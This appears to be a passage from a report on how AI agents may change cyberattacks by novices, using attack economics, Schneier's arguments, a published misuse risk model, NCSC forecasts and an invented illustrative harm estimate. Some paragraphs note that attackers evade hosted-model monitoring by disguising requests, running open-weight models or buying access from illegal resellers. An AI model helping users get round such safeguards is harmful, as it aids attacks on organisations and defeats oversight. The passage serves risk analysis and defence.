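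The difficulty of making money limited exploit kit renters and most LockBit affiliates, but it did not limit people who attacked for other reasons. Booter customers wanted to win a game or settle a quarrel, and NotPetya's makers wanted to cause destruction. Criminals who never get paid, like many LockBit affiliates, still harm their victims, so the difficulty of making money does more to reduce the number of criminals who stay in the business than to protect the victims of those who try.

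### Why most vulnerable targets escape attack

SATAN's critics expected ruin because so many machines were open to attack. The same puzzle exists for individuals, most of whom ignore a lot of security advice and come to no harm. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, two researchers at Microsoft, offered an economic explanation in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). An attacker can't usually tell in advance who is vulnerable, so has to pay the cost of trying everyone. In simplified form, an attack is worth making only if

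$$d \times g > c$$

where $c$ is the cost of trying one target, $d$ is the share of tries that succeed and $g$ is the profit from a success. Someone with a terrible password may be safe because too few other people have the same weakness to make it worth looking for.

Florêncio and Herley give several reasons why an attack that works may still not pay. It may succeed too rarely, the average victim may have too little to steal, or too many attackers may be chasing the same victims. There may also be a cheaper way to get the same money. The reasoning is similar in the work-averse attacker model, where criminals neglect new exploits while the old ones still pay.

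Cheaper attempts make more attacks worthwhile even if nobody's defences get worse. Suppose a break-in brings a criminal $2,000. If checking one company by hand takes a day's work worth $200, at least 10% of attempts have to succeed to break even. At about $4 a target, roughly what Cairn cost its main operator, 0.2% is enough. A mistake found in one company in 500 used to be too rare to look for, but now it is worth finding. Horne was essentially warning about this in November 2026.

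Novices gain less from this because they make less profit per success. Someone who can only sell the stolen access on for $50 still needs 8% of attempts to succeed, about the rate the main Cairn operator achieved. Competition will probably reduce the profit further as more people run agents against the same badly defended companies and sell the same kinds of data. The argument also depends on attackers wanting money, so it is little help in predicting the behavior of someone who is willing to spend $20 out of spite, or who uses a stolen AI account and pays nothing.

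### Schneier on ability without skill

In a July 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier focuses on who these attackers will be. He recalls that seven members of the hacker group L0pht told the US Senate in 1998 that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. The claim was partly bravado, but carrying it out would have required skill. Script kiddies needed very little skill, and he thinks AI is widening the gap between what people know how to do and what they can do.

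The most distinctive part of Schneier's argument is that the long training doctors and bridge engineers go through also teaches them a moral code. He thinks this is why few doctors poison people and few engineers blow up bridges, though any of them could. People who get the ability from a machine have not been through that training or joined a profession with rules.

Schneier does not expect technical restrictions to replace it. Companies can train their models to refuse harmful requests or report suspicious users, but models that run on a person's own computer will do neither. He thinks reporting could delay harm by a few months at best. Developers also cannot just remove the dangerous knowledge, because a model needs it to find and fix flaws.

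One of his readers objected in the comments that long training screens people as well as teaching them, because supervisors fail students who seem dangerous and impatient people give up. If so, AI removes a filter rather than a source of morality, but the result for victims is much the same. Another reader pointed out that libraries have always held plenty of dangerous information that most people can't put to practical use. That described novices with chatbots in 2025 well, but it is less convincing for agents, which act on the information themselves.

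The analogy with medicine also has a weakness. Skilled attackers in computing were never as rare as murderous doctors. Nobody needs a licence to write malware, and several of the most harmful people in this history, including the developers of Blackhole and Angler, were skilled and had no visible scruples. Adding unskilled attackers may therefore make less difference than the analogy suggests.

Another reader thought the number of novices hardly matters, because a defence that stops one will stop them all. This is right if every novice runs the same attack. If a company had a 1% chance of falling to each of 100 attempts, and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed is

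$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

If all 100 attempts were identical, the chance that at least one succeeds would stay at 1%. Attacks with exploit kits were nearly identical, because a patched browser resisted every customer of the same kit. Agents vary what they try, so their chance falls somewhere between those for identical and independent attempts, and extra attackers add more risk than they did with kits.

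### How AI agents differ from earlier tools

An exploit kit contained a fixed set of exploits and became nearly useless within a few years unless its developer added more. An AI agent can read new advisories or look for unpublished flaws in a company's in-house software. Its model doesn't learn from its attacks by default, but the user can replace the model with a newer one and keep the rest of the agent. AI-assisted novices should therefore succeed more often than exploit kit users did, and their tools should stay dangerous for longer. Defenders can still learn to recognise a particular agent framework, so its users may need updates too.

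Police could also arrest the people whom kit customers depended on. But Artex kept spreading after its developer withdrew it, and nobody can recall an open-weight model from the people who have downloaded it. So takedowns will probably reduce attacks for even less time than booter takedowns did. Police still have one familiar target, because the NCSC reports that some attackers buy access to commercial models from illegal resellers, and these resellers have customers, payments and servers.

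Earlier tools reduced the skill an attacker needed. Agents also save time, which matters to experts as much as to beginners. For novices, the biggest benefit may be less tedium, since many would-be attackers probably gave up because the work was slow and kept failing. An agent can keep trying overnight. With agents, everyone should make more attempts and more novices should persist, but novices' share of attacks won't necessarily rise.

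Monitoring lowers the forecast, because a company that hosts a model can read suspicious requests and close accounts, while Blackhole's author had no wish to report his customers. This hinders novices more than experts, who are better at disguising a request or setting up their own model. Murray and colleagues suggest including monitoring in a risk calculation by multiplying the result by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. They left it out of their own risk model because people could still get around the safeguards of leading AI models. Free open-weight models weaken this protection further, though small ones often fail badly. Schneier overstates their quality when he calls them just as good as the leading commercial models.

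Defenders can use the same models, and NCSC officials have stressed different consequences of this. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that David Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks attackers benefit more for now. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal when an exploit works and can try again if it doesn't. A defender's agent often gets no such signal, and a wrong firewall rule can shut down the business it is meant to protect. A person therefore has to approve each action and take responsibility for it, so the defender loses much of the speed of using an agent.

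However, Martin reports that the agency, in its 2026 annual review, expects defenders to keep the "structural advantage" because they own the systems and can change them. Defenders have already had some success. A British government project planned as a four-week pilot used AI to find hundreds of possible security problems in official networks, and developers of the Linux kernel patched more than a thousand flaws in one month. One of Schneier's readers described a six-month effort to clean up a company's code with AI.

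Both views can be right over different periods. When a software company fixes a flaw, it protects every customer who installs the patch, so the benefit could eventually be very large. But attackers can study each patch to find the flaw it fixes, and many customers are slow to install it. This delay probably raises the forecast for novice attacks over the next year or two and lowers it after that, except against organisations that never update, which are also the ones novices are most likely to be able to attack.

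### A quantitative model of AI misuse

Murray and colleagues tried to quantify such effects in 2025. They modelled nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each, they estimated the four factors of harm without AI, then asked how they would change if attackers had an AI that could complete a particular test task.

The tasks came from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a benchmark of 40 real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The team considered one AI at the level of the best models of October 2025 and a hypothetical one that could complete every task. The team then drew thousands of random values from the experts' ranges and multiplied them to get a spread of possible harms.

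The model's measure of how many more attacks AI would cause is its "volume uplift":

$$\text{volume uplift} = \frac{n_{\text{AI}} \times A_{\text{AI}}}{n_0 \times A_0}$$

As before, $A$ is the number of attackers and $n$ the number of attempts each makes. If the number of attackers rose from 1,000 to 1,500 and the attempts each made rose from 20 to 60, the volume uplift would be 4.5. The team separately measured changes in the chance of success, as "efficacy uplift".

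The AI models of October 2025 increased the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs. That scenario and data theft by attackers one level above amateurs had the two largest volume uplifts. For ransomware, the estimated number of people attacking small companies rose, but the number attacking large ones hardly did. This fits the history of LockBit's affiliates fairly well, since cheaper tools brought in people who struggled to break into companies at all.

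These results depend heavily on who did the estimating. Nine human experts covered only the scenario of ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. Where the two methods overlapped, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The increase in total harm based on the human experts' estimates was in some cases more than ten times as large as the increase based on the simulated experts'. With the simulated experts' estimates, harm also fell in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, partly because their ranges were narrower than the baseline's.

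The finding that the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest cause of increased harm in any scenario already looks doubtful. It came from simulated experts' estimates, which assumed that a lack of servers and the risk of detection would hold attackers back. A year later, one Cairn operator attacked 57 sites a day, and the increase in attempts per attacker became the clearest change of all. This is a single operator, and the model covers whole populations of attackers, but the estimates seem to have understated how easy it would become to make more attempts.

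A more basic problem is that the formula can estimate how much more often novices will do what they already do, but not how often they will start doing something new. If no script kiddie has ever attacked a uranium plant, to use the team's example, $A_0$ and $n_0$ are both zero and the volume uplift is undefined. The formula also assumes that defenders don't respond, and the team warns that experts' average losses may not capture rare disasters.

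### The NCSC's forecasts and their record

The NCSC has published forecasts about AI since early 2024, using the British government's standard phrases for probabilities. "Highly likely" means 80 to 90%, and "unlikely" means about 25 to 35%, so a quarter to a third of the events the agency calls unlikely should still happen.

The table compares later events with forecasts from two NCSC reports, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024) and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025).

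| Forecast | Made | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Novices gain most in phishing and nothing in moving through networks | 2024, for two years | Roughly right for chatbots, then overtaken by agents |
| AI improves existing methods instead of creating new ones | 2024 and 2025 | Right so far |
| Attackers exploit published flaws sooner | 2024 and 2025 | Right, though AI is only part of the reason |
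| Skilled criminals sell AI tools to novices as a service | 2025, to 2027 | Partly right; free tools for testers spread first |
| Fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely" | 2025, to 2027 | In doubt |

The agency was most accurate in predicting methods. The Next Web's *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (2026) reports that 88% of incidents at large British organisations in the year to August 2026 began in one of four familiar ways: exploiting internet-facing applications, exploiting remote access services, phishing, or misusing real accounts. This was one of the safer predictions, because attackers have seldom needed new methods.

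The 2024 forecast about novices is harder to judge. Few of the novices in RAND's trial finished a difficult attack with a chatbot, which supports the agency's low expectations for the later steps. Nobody seems to have measured whether novices became much better at phishing. The forecast also assumed no major breakthrough in AI and covered only the period up to early 2026, months before Artex was published, so it would be unfair to treat AI agents as evidence that it was wrong.

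The 2025 forecast has held up less well. In it, the agency expected skilled people to "remain in the loop" of advanced attacks until 2027. Since then, Claude has done most of the work in one spying campaign, by Anthropic's estimate, and Cairn has broken into companies on short instructions. People still chose the targets and goals, so the agency could fairly say that nobody had automated the whole attack. Whether those people needed to be skilled is more doubtful, since agents also solved RAND's challenges with only simple prompts.

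Official counts have lagged behind events. In September 2026 Martin wrote that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the large number of new patches, and he repeated this on 3 November. Three weeks later the NCSC announced a marked rise that had begun in September. The annual review could not have shown this rise, because its figures (1,831 reports of attacks, 80 of which the agency rated as nationally significant) stop at the end of August.

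In projections that now run to 2028, the NCSC considers it highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure, and that China, Russia and other states will use AI routinely in their operations. It also projects that attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that the agency expects attackers to use AI mainly to speed up and expand existing techniques. The NCSC still doesn't expect them to hand over whole attacks to autonomous systems.

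That last expectation may prove wrong before 2028. On 1 December, four weeks after the annual review, the agency told organisations to reassess their risk because two AI models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest practice network. The network contained no planted flaw. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the agency called this "a significant step up in cyber capability".

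Some of the projections will be hard to score. A single ransomware attack on a water company would fulfil the infrastructure projection, whether it caused an hour's inconvenience or a month without water. The terms "routinely" and "at scale" have no agreed thresholds. None of the published projections includes an estimate of how many novices will attack or how much of the damage they will do.

### An illustrative forecast

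The four factors of harm can at least show what such an estimate would depend on. The forecast below covers one year of novices' attacks on organisations in an imaginary country about the size of Britain. Its numbers are invented, though the earlier cases suggest some limits on them.

| Factor | Without agents | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices who attack organisations | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
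| Attempts each per year | 10 | 20 | 100 | 500 |
| Chance of success | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Average loss per success | $10,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Yearly harm | $2 million | $1 million | $300 million | $90 billion |

The number of novices will rise modestly because most people don't want to attack anyone, even when it is easy. Attempts per novice will rise much more, but will stay far below the Cairn operator's 1,200 in three weeks because many novices will lose interest. Their success rate will stay below that operator's 8% because they will probably choose worse targets.

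The average loss has the widest range because rare disasters can raise it so much. Most break-ins might cost about $1,000, as when an agent reaches a website with nothing valuable on it. But if one success in 25,000 caused as much damage as the $2.5 billion attack on Jaguar Land Rover, that alone would add $100,000 to the average. The average also depends on whose losses count. The carmaker's own direct costs were about £196 million, according to The Next Web, or roughly a tenth of the $2.5 billion estimate.

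The extremes in the bottom row require all four factors to be at their lowest or highest together, which is improbable. The high case also implies 900,000 break-ins in a year, many of which would have to hit the same companies. A more reasonable range treats the factors as independent. The low and high values differ from the middle by factors of 2, 5, 3 and 10, which combine as

$$e^{\sqrt{(\ln 2)^2 + (\ln 5)^2 + (\ln 3)^2 + (\ln 10)^2}} \approx 22$$

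Dividing and multiplying $300 million by 22 gives a range of about $14 million to $6.6 billion. The factors are not independent, because people who make many more attempts will reach better-defended targets and fail more often, which would narrow the range somewhat.

Most of the rise comes from more attempts and a higher chance of success. Between the first column and the middle case, attempts grow tenfold and the chance of success grows 7.5-fold, while the number of novices only doubles. The loss per success accounts for about 55% of the uncertainty, as measured by the squared terms in the formula. Attempts account for 27%, the chance of success for 13% and the number of novices for 5%.

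The figure for the number of novices is low because their number is assumed to be predictable to within a factor of two. If it could plausibly be ten times higher or lower than the middle case, it would matter as much as the loss per success. A single booter had half a million accounts, so a number that high is possible for a service that is cheap, complete and easy to find.

Even a large rise in harm from novices could be small compared with the harm other attackers do. Government research cited in the annual review puts the yearly cost of malicious cyber activity to British organisations at £14.7 billion, or nearly $20 billion. The middle case would add 1.5% to a total of that size, and the top of the narrower range would add a third. If agents made existing attackers 10% more harmful, that would add almost $2 billion, more than six times what novices would add in the middle case.
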